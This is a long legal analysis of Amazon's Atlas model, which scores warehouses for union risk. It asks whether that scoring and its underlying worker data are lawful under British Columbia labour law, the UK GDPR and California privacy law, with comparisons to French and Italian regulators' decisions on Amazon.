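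The site rankings are more closely connected to Delta, because Amazon had put the warehouse in Tier 1. But a ranking shows only that Amazon expected or knew of union activity there, and its knowledge was not in dispute after a public campaign and a certification.

The board held that Unifor could not use the documents to prove the complaints it had already made. It did not decide whether scoring sites for union risk with Atlas is lawful, and it did not find that the documents showed no hostility to unions. Unifor could put the same documents forward in a new complaint about the scoring, where their relevance would be much easier to show. Justin Gniposky, the union's organising director, said in June that Unifor might also ask the board to reconsider.

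### The imposed contract

The BC Labour Relations Board's *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC* (4 August 2026) shows that bargaining began in October 2025, not in December, the date given by Rosenblum and by Unifor itself in February 2026. The union served notice in October, and the parties met on about 11 days between then and February. Amazon told the board that bargaining had been under way since 30 October.

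A mediator joined in March 2026 and gave up on an agreement in May. He blamed Amazon for making its wage offer late and for its position on productivity, quality and "inactive time" (time when a worker is not recorded as working). Amazon wanted Unifor to accept that the company's current rules were reasonable and to let the company change them in line with its other warehouses in the province. It said it would "never" give up this demand. The mediator thought this ruled out real bargaining over some of the issues that mattered most to the union. Amazon called its position hard bargaining and pointed out that Unifor had provisionally accepted an attendance clause with the same structure.

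Andres Barker, the board's associate chair, ordered arbitration. His main reason was Amazon's conduct before and after certification, which a 2019 amendment to the Code allows the board to consider when it has certified a union as a remedy. No earlier written decision in such a dispute had discussed that power. Barker found that the hiring, the anti-union campaign and the withheld pay review had together damaged the union's ability to negotiate, and that anti-union animus had tainted some of these actions. Amazon argued that the workers should be free to use their constitutional right to strike instead. Barker gave this argument limited weight, partly because the workers' union was asking for arbitration.

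The arbitrator, Jim Dorsey, set the terms on 13 November 2026. According to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026), the agreement lasts three years and raises hourly pay to $29 by the time it expires. It also provides severance pay of up to 18 weeks. Amazon answered that the terms largely match what the workers already had, and that compulsory union dues of up to C$1,064 in the first year could leave some of them with less money.

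The contract may not last. ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) reports that the company has asked the provincial Supreme Court to suspend it and to overturn the order for arbitration. Some employees have also applied to remove the union. The workers have voted, but the board sealed the ballot box while it considers whether Amazon's illegal acts should defeat the application. Doorey explains that if the application proceeds and the vote went against Unifor, the contract becomes void.

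While the contract lasts, it may give Delta workers another way to challenge Atlas. Canadian arbitrators generally expect workplace rules to be reasonable, and they weigh an employer's reasons for surveillance against its effect on employees. Unifor could therefore file a grievance about how Amazon collects and uses workers' comments, without proving that Amazon meant to stop a union. It could matter whether Dorsey accepted Amazon's clause on productivity rules, which Unifor did not mention when it announced the terms. Workers elsewhere in Canada would still have to rely on labour boards and privacy law.

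### Interference without proof of motive

A new complaint about Atlas would most naturally rely on section 6(1). That section does not refer to the employer's reasons, unlike section 6(3)(a), which covers action an employer takes because someone supports a union. There is therefore a decent argument that interference can be unlawful whatever the employer intended. The pay ruling shows that Amazon can break the Code without a finding of animus, but it did not settle how section 6(1) works. It concerned the freeze on conditions, where the board compares the employer's conduct with its normal practice.

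In practice, a labour board will find it hard to ignore motive, because almost any business decision, such as a shift change or a new warehouse, can affect a union drive, and the board is unlikely to rule against every decision that does. Where the employer has an ordinary business reason, a union usually has to prove either anti-union hostility or a serious effect on organising. Amazon's stated aim of finding sites that need support is such a reason. It explains the temperature readings and injury records quite well, but is less convincing for a log of union cards.

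Unifor would also have to show what Atlas interfered with, because recording a score in a spreadsheet does not by itself stop anyone from joining a union. Coercion under section 9 would be no easier to prove. As in American law, the problem is that workers who had not heard of the model could not have felt coerced by it.

The log has a more direct effect, at least if it identifies people. The Code's card system depends on workers being able to sign without their employer finding out. If managers record who has signed, they defeat that protection even if they never punish anybody. Unifor still invites workers at Amazon's other warehouses around Vancouver to speak to an organiser "in confidence", and such a log would make that promise hard to keep. An entry that gives only a site and a date does much less harm, although Amazon still learns from it that a drive has begun.

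### Surveillance of organisers

Canadian labour boards have long treated spying on organisers as interference, though the older cases mostly involve people rather than software. In 1983, for example, the Ontario board ruled against Securicor, a security firm, over an undercover agent placed among a manufacturer's workers. The deception made the breach fairly plain, because such an agent gets close to union supporters by pretending to be one of them and reports what they would never have told a manager.

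If Amazon's account is right, Atlas differs greatly from this, because reading the company's own message board and public forums involves no such deception. Canadian law also has no developed equivalent of the American rule on the "impression of surveillance", so Unifor could not simply rely on *Flexsteel* and would have to argue its case under the general ban on interference. A board would probably want to know how each piece of information reached the model.

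In its training slides, Amazon tells managers not to threaten, interrogate or spy, which could support its claim that it gathers information lawfully. But it also advises them to talk often with "informal leaders", which could help Unifor because it means Amazon wanted more than what managers happened to overhear. A worker who has a friendly chat with a supervisor every day may not realise that the supervisor hopes to learn about the union. That is much milder than planting an agent, and a board might well allow it.

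A written instruction would not protect Amazon if its managers ignored it, because section 6 also covers people who act on an employer's behalf. At Delta, the board found that managers had used implied threats and inducements, both of which the slides forbid. It is not clear whether those managers had seen the slides. If they had, they did not follow them, and a board would have little reason to assume that managers followed the ban on spying.

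One slide gives managers examples of what a union could do with the personal details on a membership card, such as sending people to a worker's home. Gniposky told Sagan that Unifor's campaign did not involve this. The warning may be lawful if it is accurate, but it would be hard to reconcile with a log in which Amazon's own managers had noted who signed a card.

### What delay would do

The British Columbia Code sets no fixed deadline for an unfair labour practice complaint, but the board can dismiss one for undue delay. Unifor has had the documents since at least May 2026, so it would need to explain a delay of about seven months if it filed a complaint in December. It could reasonably say that it first tried to use the documents in its existing cases, and that its request for reconsideration, if it made one, took time. Amazon would reply that a union with experienced lawyers could have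 filed a separate complaint the day after the ruling. Unifor had amended another of its complaints in September 2025, so it knew how to add an allegation.

Alberta has a stricter time limit. Its board may refuse a complaint made more than 90 days after the complainant knew, or ought to have known, the facts. If Sagan's article of 1 June gave enough notice, that period ended on 30 August. If the period began with Fong's article of 14 September, it ends on 13 December 2026. Ontario has no fixed limit, but its board can also decline to hear an old complaint.

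As in the United States, a complaint about a recent score or log entry would avoid much of this problem. It also makes sense to choose a warehouse where workers are organising now. At Delta, the board has already certified the union to remedy Amazon's conduct in 2023 and 2024, so it would have little reason to revisit those events. At New Westminster, a finding that Amazon had used the log to defeat an organising drive could support an order to stop the practice, or even another remedial certification.

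### The finding that would settle the point

A board would need to find out whether Amazon used Atlas to decide how to respond to a union drive. At Delta, for example, the managers who discussed hiring 50 to 100 people were reacting to a campaign. If they learned of the campaign, or of how quickly it was growing, from the log of card signings, then Atlas was part of an operation that the board has already found unlawful, and Amazon would struggle to defend similar use at another warehouse.

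Unifor's drive became public in 2023, and managers may have heard about it from the union's leaflets or from workers on the floor. If they never looked at a union-risk score, and the log contains only what anyone in the building could see, Unifor would have to argue that writing it down was itself interference, and it would probably lose.

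## Whether a warehouse score uses personal data under UK law

A British warehouse worker could have a data protection claim over Atlas without proving that Amazon opposed a union or even acted on the score. The worker would have to prove that Amazon used personal data, which is much easier to prove for the inputs to Atlas than for a building's score.

The rules are in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. Parliament amended both in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but left the definition of personal data alone. (An earlier bill, which fell before the 2024 election, would have narrowed it.)

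The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how employers can comply in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. In a companion page, *Employment practices and data protection*, the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects employers to do unless they have a good reason not to.

### From a worker's post to a site score

Data protection law regulates "processing", which includes collecting, storing, combining and deleting personal data. An organisation has to justify each step, so it matters which part of Atlas is covered by Amazon's denial.

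Amazon first collects the inputs, some of which are personal data. Training records, survey answers linked to a login and accident reports are about individuals, unlike the temperature outside a warehouse. Rosenblum describes the inputs as information on workers' "thoughts and behaviors", but even a staff number beside a completed course is personal data. A record of who was hurt in an accident is health data, which has the same extra protection as data on union membership.

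Amazon then analyses what it has collected. Using a program to search an identifiable worker's post for keywords is processing, even if the program keeps only a count and no manager reads the post. Removing names is also processing.

The score is the last stage of the processing, and Amazon's statement to Breese about site-level activity fits this stage well. But an anonymous result does not exempt the earlier stages from data protection law. A hospital that publishes its average waiting time still has to protect the patient records used to calculate it.

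Amazon could reply that the Atlas team never sees those records. If the human resources department counts how many people left in March and passes on only the total, Atlas may hold no personal data about leavers, and the counting would be easy to justify. This argument is weaker for comments, because someone has to analyse the posts before there is a total to pass on. The appendix is attached to training slides for managers in Canada, so Amazon may also have left some inputs out for British sites.

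### The test of identifiability

Information can be personal data without including a name if someone could identify the person directly or indirectly. Under Recital 26 of the UK GDPR, which helps courts interpret the definition, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology.

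In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a website operator's records of visitors' changing internet addresses could be personal data, because the operator could legally get help to identify the visitors. Most British courts must still follow that decision because it predates Brexit. An employer can usually identify people much more easily than a website operator can, since it has the rosters, logins and scanner records itself.

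An unsigned post can more easily be personal data when it comes from a small group. Suppose someone posts anonymously on the staff board that the night shift at the receiving dock has not had a full break all week, and Amazon's software labels the post "breaks, negative, receiving, nights". Twelve people work that shift. A manager checks the roster and rules out two who were on leave, then uses scanner records to rule out nine who took all their breaks, which leaves one person. If Amazon was reasonably likely to make those checks, the post and its label were personal data even before the manager started looking.

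Suppose Amazon asks all 2,500 workers at the site to rate their breaks from 1 to 5, and keeps only the average. If one worker changes an answer from 5 to 1, the average moves by 0.0016, and nobody could trace that to a person. In a group of 12, the same change moves the average by a third of a point. If all 12 give their breaks a 1, the average reveals every answer. A manager who has the averages for the whole site and for everyone except the night shift could also work out the night shift's average by subtraction.

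The labour score for Coventry, where about 3,000 people work, is like the average over 2,500. Amazon's "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion" could take a manager back to the group of 12, so the size of the smallest group a manager can look at is important. Some employers hide survey results for small teams for this reason, but the published documents do not show whether Amazon does.

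Amazon told MPs that survey answers are anonymous, which is true if it keeps no link between an answer and a worker and the groups are large. If a central team keeps a key that links them, the answers are only "pseudonymised" and remain personal data for Amazon, even if local managers cannot see the names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. That could help a separate company that analyses the answers for Amazon, but not the company that holds the key. British courts do not have to follow the ruling.

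### When the data reveals union membership

Article 9 of the UK GDPR treats data "revealing" trade union membership as special category data, but it does not mention complaints, grievances or organising. A post about missed breaks is therefore ordinary personal data, if it is personal data at all, because many people who would never join a union complain about breaks. A post in which an identifiable worker mentions joining GMB is special category data. A manager's note that a named worker was recruiting for the union in the canteen very probably is too.

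Strike records are harder to classify because non-members can join a lawful strike. A record that someone stopped work on a GMB strike day makes union membership much more likely but does not prove it.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice took a broad view of inferences like this in case C-184/20. Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published some of this information online. Readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that data which can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, is special category data.

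This decision does not bind British courts, because it came after the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 they may still take it into account, and they probably would, since Article 9 has the same wording on this point in EU and UK law. But they might hesitate to read the article as broadly, because a very broad reading would give special protection to a lot of routine information, such as a surname that suggests someone's religion or a lunch order that suggests an illness.

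The ICO's separate guidance on special category data has a narrower test, based on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation meant to draw it. An employer that sets out to infer whether someone belongs to a union is processing special category data even if its guess is unreliable. That is a problem for Amazon if it used identifiable workers' posts to work out who supported GMB. If its software only drew conclusions about buildings, Amazon could fairly say that it did not infer anyone's membership.

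A prediction that a named worker will join a union next year is harder to classify as special category data, because there is no membership yet to reveal. A court might extend Article 9 to it, since the worker needs much the same protection, but that would stretch the wording. The 2025 Act lets ministers add special categories by regulation, so they could protect predicted membership without another Act. Even if Article 9 did not apply, the prediction would still be ordinary personal data, and the worker could challenge it as unfair.

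### The conditions an employer could claim

An employer that handles special category data needs a lawful basis, as it does for any personal data, and also one of ten conditions. A general business interest is not one of them. The conditions that Amazon might try are these:

| Condition | When an employer could use it | Difficulty for Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Workers can refuse without any penalty | The ICO thinks the imbalance of power usually rules this out |
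| Employment law | The employer has a legal duty to keep accident records | Amazon would have to name the legal duty or right that the scoring serves |
| Information the person has manifestly made public | A worker gives a television interview as a GMB member | Telling a colleague or posting under a username is not the same |
| Legal claims | The employer is defending a tribunal case | Routine forecasting is not part of a legal claim |
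| Substantial public interest | A bank uses CCTV to detect crime | Avoiding a union is not among the purposes that the 2018 Act lists |
| Research and statistics | A research body studies union membership | The work has to be in the public interest |

None of these conditions fits a log of named union supporters well. The employment law condition would cover Amazon's original accident records, but not automatically their use to predict a strike. Amazon could avoid that problem by giving the model only the monthly number of injuries.

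An employer may also need a condition for information it did not set out to collect. The ICO gives the example of a bank that scans all staff emails for fraud. The scan could pick up messages to union representatives, so the ICO advises the bank to identify a condition beforehand. A keyword search through everything workers write on Voice of the Associate carries a similar risk, particularly at Coventry, where workers were discussing a union ballot in 2024. Amazon would have to show that its purpose outweighed that risk and delete what it did not need.

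### The legitimate-interests balance

For ordinary personal data, Amazon would almost certainly rely on "legitimate interests", the most flexible lawful basis. The ICO considers consent usually unsuitable between employer and worker, and thinks employers will rarely need to monitor workers to perform an employment contract. The 2025 Act added a basis for "recognised legitimate interests", such as national security and preventing crime. Organisations relying on it can skip the usual balancing exercise, but it does not cover finding out where workers may unionise.

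An employer that relies on legitimate interests must have a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that its workers' interests and rights do not override its own interests. Amazon's declared purpose of finding sites where workers need support is easily legitimate. Avoiding a union is harder to justify as a purpose, but British law allows an employer to prefer not to have one, so Amazon might meet the purpose requirement even if it openly stated that aim.

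It is harder to show that the data is necessary. Amazon can find broken scanners from repair requests and overheated buildings from thermometers, so it would need to explain what it gains from also reading Reddit. It could reasonably answer that workers may mention problems there that they would not report to a manager, but that does not explain why it needs to know who wrote a post.

The workers' interests in the balance are their privacy and their freedom to organise. The ICO warns that legitimate interests may be the wrong basis if workers would not reasonably expect the monitoring, or if some would be likely to object once they understood it. Garfield Hylton objected as soon as GMB told him about Atlas, and he is unlikely to be the only one.

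Amazon would probably pass this test if it used a warehouse-wide survey average to decide which repairs to make, but would probably fail if it searched identifiable workers' posts for support for GMB. Most of what the documents describe falls between these two cases.

The 2025 Act also lists sending employees' data within a corporate group for internal administration as an example of processing that may serve a legitimate interest. This could help explain why a team in the United States had data from Coventry. But Amazon would still have to do the balancing exercise and comply with the separate rules on sending personal data abroad.

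If Amazon relies on legitimate interests to process a worker's data, the worker can object for reasons specific to their own situation. A GMB representative, for example, might object that analysing their posts could expose what members had told them in confidence. Amazon would then have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds for continuing or needed the data for a legal claim.

### Fairness, notice and survey answers

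The ICO defines fair monitoring as monitoring that workers would reasonably expect and that has no unjustified adverse effects on them. A worker who complains about a dirty toilet on Voice of the Associate expects a manager to read the complaint, but might be dismayed to learn that it had raised the building's union-risk rating.

Amazon must tell workers what personal data it collects and why. A privacy notice saying that Amazon analyses feedback "to improve the workplace" would probably be too vague if Amazon also analysed it to predict union activity. Hylton's surprise suggests that any notice was not very prominent, but one worker's recollection is weak evidence of what Amazon told thousands of people.

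The ICO has stricter rules for covert monitoring, which an employer can rarely justify except to investigate suspected crime or gross misconduct, and joining a union is neither. But the guidance defines covert monitoring as monitoring designed to keep workers unaware. Nothing published shows whether Amazon decided to hide Atlas or just wrote a poor privacy notice, which would break a different rule.

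Survey answers raise a further problem, because Amazon may have collected them for one purpose and used them for another. The ICO gives the example of an employer that records connections to its office network to see whether it has enough desks. The employer should not reuse those records to manage performance without a new lawful basis and without reassessing whether the new use is proportionate. Under the 2025 Act, an employer deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one must consider the link between them, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. Asking workers about their supervisors in order to improve supervision is quite closely linked to finding warehouses where workers are unhappy, but less so to predicting union campaigns.

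Amazon's best argument is that Atlas produces statistics. The law treats statistical use as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. The 2025 Act defines such use as producing aggregate results that are not personal data, without using the results or the underlying data for decisions about a particular person. A score used only to decide which warehouse got new fans could meet that definition. The argument would fail if a manager used the same data to identify who was behind a discussion and then spoke to them about it. Even purely statistical use would need a lawful basis.

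### Scraped Reddit posts

Personal data is still protected when it is on a public website. A Reddit username is an online identifier. It does not reveal a name by itself, but people often mention their shift, their job and how long they have worked there in their posts. A manager at the warehouse might recognise the writer from three or four posts. Deleting the usernames may not prevent this, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the original.

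An organisation that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. It is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, and Amazon could reasonably claim that exemption for thousands of people it knows only by username. The ICO would still expect Amazon to publish a notice. Amazon could also easily have told its own workers that it collected posts about its warehouses.

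The condition for information that a person has made public is also a weak basis for using anonymous posts. If someone writes under a username about joining GMB and Amazon works out who they are, Amazon has made a connection between that person and the union that they chose not to publish.

The UK GDPR would probably still apply if a team in Seattle did the scraping. It covers processing in connection with a company's UK establishment, and it can also cover an organisation abroad that monitors the behaviour of people in the UK.

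### The impact assessment and automated decisions

An employer must carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to cause a high risk to people. This is a written analysis of the risks and how the employer will reduce them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives keystroke monitoring and performance management that could cost workers money as examples of high-risk processing. Atlas is not among these examples, but a model that combines accident records, survey answers and comments from thousands of workers to forecast union activity would very likely qualify. The ICO advises employers to do an assessment even when they see no specific high risk. If Amazon found a high risk that it could not reduce, it would have to consult the ICO before going ahead.

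The ICO also expects employers to ask workers or their representatives for their views, and to record the reason if they decide not to. Amazon might not have wanted to consult GMB about a tool for predicting where GMB would organise, but it would have had to record that reason.

The rules on automated decisions probably do not apply to a labour score. They cover decisions that a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The 2025 Act rewrote the rules to allow such decisions more widely, with safeguards including a right to human review. A labour score is about a building, and as far as anyone outside Amazon knows, managers decide how to respond to it. Putting Coventry in Tier 1 did not in itself change anyone's pay or job. The rules would become relevant if software used the tier to cut particular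 workers' shifts and no manager properly considered the result.

### The French and Italian cases

Regulators elsewhere in Europe have examined how Amazon handles warehouse workers' data, though no published decision concerns Atlas. In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. Each warehouse employee had a scanner that recorded tasks in real time, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators.

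The CNIL objected to three measurements in particular. One flagged items that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, another recorded when a scanner was inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third measured activity just before and after breaks. *Employee monitoring costs Amazon €32m*, which the British law firm Shoosmiths published before the appeal, explains that the CNIL would have let Amazon use detailed data to coach workers in real time but wanted it to use aggregated data to manage performance.

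Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, found those three measurements lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The court accepted, for example, that the 1.25-second alert was meant to catch storage mistakes and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days. Amazon did not contest other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly.

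The ruling helps Amazon in one respect, because a score for a whole building seems less intrusive than the timer on an individual worker's scanner that the French court accepted. However, the court relied on the narrow purpose of each measurement and the limited circumstances that triggered it, whereas Atlas combines hundreds of data points to predict several kinds of labour action. The ruling on retention may be more useful to workers. Amazon analysed three months of comments for Atlas, and it would have to justify keeping them for that long if it could trace them to individuals. The court did not set a general limit of 31 days, so three months might be reasonable for spotting a trend.

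The Italian case is closer to the issue of union records. From 9 to 12 February 2026, inspectors from Italy's regulator, the Garante, visited Amazon's warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, which has about 1,800 employees. They found a platform that prompted managers to talk to workers returning from absences and gave them a free-text box for notes. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) records what managers wrote there, including details of workers' illnesses, family troubles and strikes. One manager described a worker as firmly pro-union and wrote that the worker's behaviour needed monitoring. Another noted that a worker's strike absences had stopped since their last conversation on the subject. A third wrote down what a worker had said about a union meeting.

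Amazon's policy was to keep these notes throughout a worker's employment and for up to ten years afterwards. The Garante ordered Amazon to stop using the notes immediately and to report within seven days on its checks for similar notes at every other Italian site with the platform. Amazon said in a statement that protecting employees' data was "an absolute priority" and that it was examining the order, according to The Star's *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026). The order was an urgent measure during an unfinished inquiry, and no final decision has been found.

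These notes resemble Amazon's log of "employee relations events" more than its site scores. They also show that a system meant for something as ordinary as welcoming people back to work can accumulate union information if managers have a free-text field. This does not prove that British managers did the same, but Amazon cannot rule it out just by describing what it designed Atlas to do.

The Garante found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, data minimisation, retention and special category data, all of which have close equivalents in the UK GDPR. It also relied on an Italian law that forbids employers to investigate facts irrelevant to a worker's professional ability. Britain has no such law, and it dropped the article of the EU regulation that allows countries to set special rules for employment. A British case over similar notes would therefore depend on the UK GDPR's general principles.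 It would still be strong, because Amazon would struggle to explain why it needed to keep a named worker's views on a strike for ten years.

Neither decision binds the ICO or a British court. Both also concern records about individual workers, so they offer little help to someone challenging a score for a building of 3,000 people.

### How to find out what Amazon holds

Any worker at Coventry or Sutton Coldfield can ask Amazon for a copy of their personal data. Amazon normally has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. The 2025 Act confirms that Amazon only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, so a precise request is better than one for "everything in Atlas". A worker could ask for entries about them in the log of employee relations events, any survey answers linked to them, and any label that the keyword analysis attached to their posts. They could also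 ask why Amazon used this information and who received it.

Amazon would not have to include the building's score if the score is not personal data. It might also withhold some of the rest under the 2018 Act's exemption for personal data used in "management forecasting or management planning", which applies where disclosure would be likely to prejudice the business. That wording fits Atlas closely. The exemption can also limit the duty to tell workers about the processing, but only as far as the prejudice requires, and it does not give Amazon a lawful basis for the processing. Now that the press has described the model in detail, Amazon would find it harder to show that telling a worker about their own log entry would do much damage.

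If a worker challenges a refusal in court, the judge can look at the disputed material before deciding whether the worker may see it. A reply that Amazon holds nothing would be some evidence for its denial, and a hundred such replies would be stronger evidence, though their weight would depend on where Amazon looked. One log entry naming a GMB member would show that the denial was wrong.

The ICO can demand more information than a worker can, and it need not wait for a complaint. The 2025 Act makes clear that it can require specific documents. The most useful would be the impact assessment for Atlas, which ought to list the inputs for British sites, the smallest group a manager can examine, who sees the results and how long Amazon keeps the data. The Italian inspectors quoted from Amazon's assessment of the Passo Corese platform, but they also exported the notes, which showed what managers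 had typed. The ICO would likewise need both the assessment and the underlying data. If Amazon has no assessment for Atlas, it would have to explain why it saw no high risk in a system that, by its own description, draws on what its workers write.

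## Workers' data rights in the United States and Canada

Amazon used the same model to rank its warehouses in San Bernardino, California, and Bessemer, Alabama, but only the California workers have a general right to see the personal information the company holds about them. In Canada, British Columbia limits what an employer may collect about its staff, while Ontario mainly requires larger employers to write a policy on monitoring. None of these laws clearly forbids scoring a building for union risk, though several could apply to the records Amazon used to calculate the score.

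### The gap in US federal law

Congress has never passed a general privacy statute that covers employees. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and one of his deputies explain that federal privacy law developed sector by sector (Bonta and Lee, 2022). Its separate acts for health care providers and insurers, financial institutions, and online services that collect data from children under 13 do not cover warehouse operators.

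Two other federal laws are more relevant but probably do not help workers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on workers that an employer buys from an outside agency, whereas Amazon appears to run Atlas itself. Federal wiretapping law restricts the interception of private messages, but workers who use Voice of the Associate are posting on Amazon's own message board. Any right to see or challenge the data therefore has to come from state law.

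### Who and what California protects

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) applies to large businesses that hold information about "consumers", which the Act defines as California residents. Employers had an exemption for most staff data until 1 January 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give the example of an insurance company that must tell its employees and job applicants what information it collects about them. Amazon has the same duty to its warehouse workers in San Bernardino and Riverside.

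The regulations list union membership as sensitive personal information, alongside racial origin and religious belief, but they do not list interest in joining a union. They mention "interest in unionizing" only in the definition of "performance at work", which excludes both that interest and union membership. An employer therefore cannot treat a measure of union sympathy as a measure of job performance, but a note that a worker seems interested in joining the Teamsters may still be ordinary personal information.

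The regulations do not settle whether a record of a signed union card reveals union membership. A card usually authorises the union to represent the worker, and it may or may not also be an application to join. Workers could argue that the record reveals membership, and Amazon could answer that the signer was not yet a member.

California also protects conclusions that a business draws about people. Bonta and Lee treat an inference as personal information if the business both drew it from the kinds of information the Act lists, which include employment records and online activity, and used it to create a profile of the person. One of their examples is the label "likely voter", and "likely to sign a union card" would be the same kind of label.

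The CCPA excludes much of what people publish about themselves, so Amazon might not have to hand over a public Reddit post. But according to the California attorney general, an inference about an identifiable person counts as personal information even if the business based it on public material. On that reading, if Amazon matched a Reddit user to a worker at San Bernardino and marked that worker as pro-union, it would have to disclose the label on request. Attorney general opinions do not bind California's courts, though judges generally give them weight.

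Amazon has a good argument that the labour score is exempt as "aggregate consumer information". BCLP's *What qualifies as aggregate or de-identified information under the CCPA?* (2020) quotes the definition, which covers information about a group that is "not linked or reasonably linkable to any consumer or household". A single score for a whole warehouse easily meets that definition, for much the same reasons as in Britain. The definition excludes collections of individual records with the names removed, so Amazon could not use the exemption for a spreadsheet with one line per worker.

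### Notice and purpose in California

An employer must tell workers, at or before the time it collects their information, which categories it collects and why. It may not collect other categories without a new notice. Unless workers consent, it must also keep to purposes they would reasonably expect, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the setting in which it collected the data.

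To judge compatibility, the California Privacy Protection Agency looks at how closely the new purpose is linked to what people expected. It considers the link strong when a business uses a customer's data to repair the service they asked for, and weak when it uses data from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition software. As in Britain, using survey answers to forecast a union drive would be harder to justify than using them to fix the problems they describe. But the link is perhaps stronger than in the facial recognition example, because both uses concern the same workplace.

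Amazon could make the practice easier to defend by stating plainly that it analyses comments to predict labour disputes, since the regulations take account of how specific and prominent the disclosure was. Such a notice would also tell every worker in California about Atlas, which Amazon may not have wanted. Even with a clear notice, Amazon would have to show that it collected no more than it needed and that the possible harm to workers was proportionate.

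Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to Californian employment law, notes that workers also have the right to limit the use of their sensitive information and that a business may not discriminate against them for exercising their privacy rights. A Teamsters member at San Bernardino could tell Amazon to stop using a record of their membership to draw conclusions about them, but they would first have to know or suspect that the record existed.

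### California's risk assessments

Since 1 January 2026, California has also required businesses to assess the risks of certain kinds of processing before they begin. Two of these kinds could apply to the records Amazon used to produce the score, although scoring a building is not itself one of them.

The first trigger for an assessment is any processing of sensitive personal information. Employers are exempt for a few routine tasks, such as payroll and benefits, but not for monitoring union activity. If Amazon's log of employee relations events names union members in California, the company needs an assessment whether or not it uses AI.

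The second trigger is automated processing that infers a worker's interests, predispositions or behaviour from "systematic observation" of that person at work. The regulations define this as methodical and regular or continuous observation, and their examples include video recording and location trackers. Software that regularly reads everything an identifiable worker posts on Voice of the Associate might qualify. Monitoring Reddit posts that a worker writes at home probably would not, because the rule covers people while they act as employees. Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing* (2025) lists tools that "flag anomalies in internal communications" among the human resources systems that may now need an assessment.

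Union offices also appear on a list of "sensitive locations" that includes clinics and places of worship. A business that uses automated processing to infer a person's interests from their presence at one of these locations must assess the risks. This would cover software that tracked workers' phones to a Teamsters hall, but not Whole Foods' measure of each store's distance from a union office, which did not involve tracking anyone.

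In the assessment, Amazon would have to state its purpose, the minimum information it needs, how long it keeps that information and what harm workers could suffer. The regulations do not allow a generic purpose such as "to improve our services". Amazon's statement to Breese that Atlas shows "where associates need more support" might also be too generic. The company would have to explain what kind of support it meant.

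The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. But the business itself weighs the risks and benefits, and it may consult workers or their representatives but does not have to. It must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, which can include a large number of complaints from the people affected. Organisers could use that rule if hundreds of Californian workers objected to Atlas in writing, but only if Amazon already had an assessment to update.

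In California, businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess data processing that they began before 2026 and have continued since (Thompson Coburn, 2026). Atlas was in use by 2024, so Amazon could lawfully still have no Californian assessment of it. From 1 April 2028, businesses must report each year to the state's privacy agency, giving the number of assessments and the categories of data but not the reasoning behind the assessments. The agency or the attorney general can demand a full assessment at any time, and the business then has 30 days to supply it.

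### Automated decisions in California

From 1 January 2027, a California employer that uses automated decision technology for significant decisions about workers must tell them beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in some cases let them opt out. Significant decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the allocation of work. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, calls these the strictest requirements of their kind in the country.

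These rules would probably not apply to Atlas, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids them if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. A manager who sees that San Bernardino is in Tier 1 and then decides whether to send a team there seems to meet that standard. Sending the team would also not be a decision about any particular worker's pay or job.

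An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), was much wider. It would have covered technology whose output was only "a key factor" in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in deciding something about a person. It would also have covered spreadsheet formulas that employers use to choose whom to dismiss. The draft would have been hard to apply to Atlas, because Atlas's score describes a site, but it would have applied if Amazon had also scored individual workers and given the results to managers.

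If Amazon let the software cut shifts at low-scoring warehouses without real review by a manager, workers would be entitled to notice and an explanation. They might not be entitled to opt out, because the regulations make an exception to that right for systems that an employer uses solely to allocate work or pay. To rely on the exception, the employer must show that the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate on protected characteristics. Californian discrimination law protects characteristics such as race, sex and disability, but not union membership. The same limitation applies to California's separate rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

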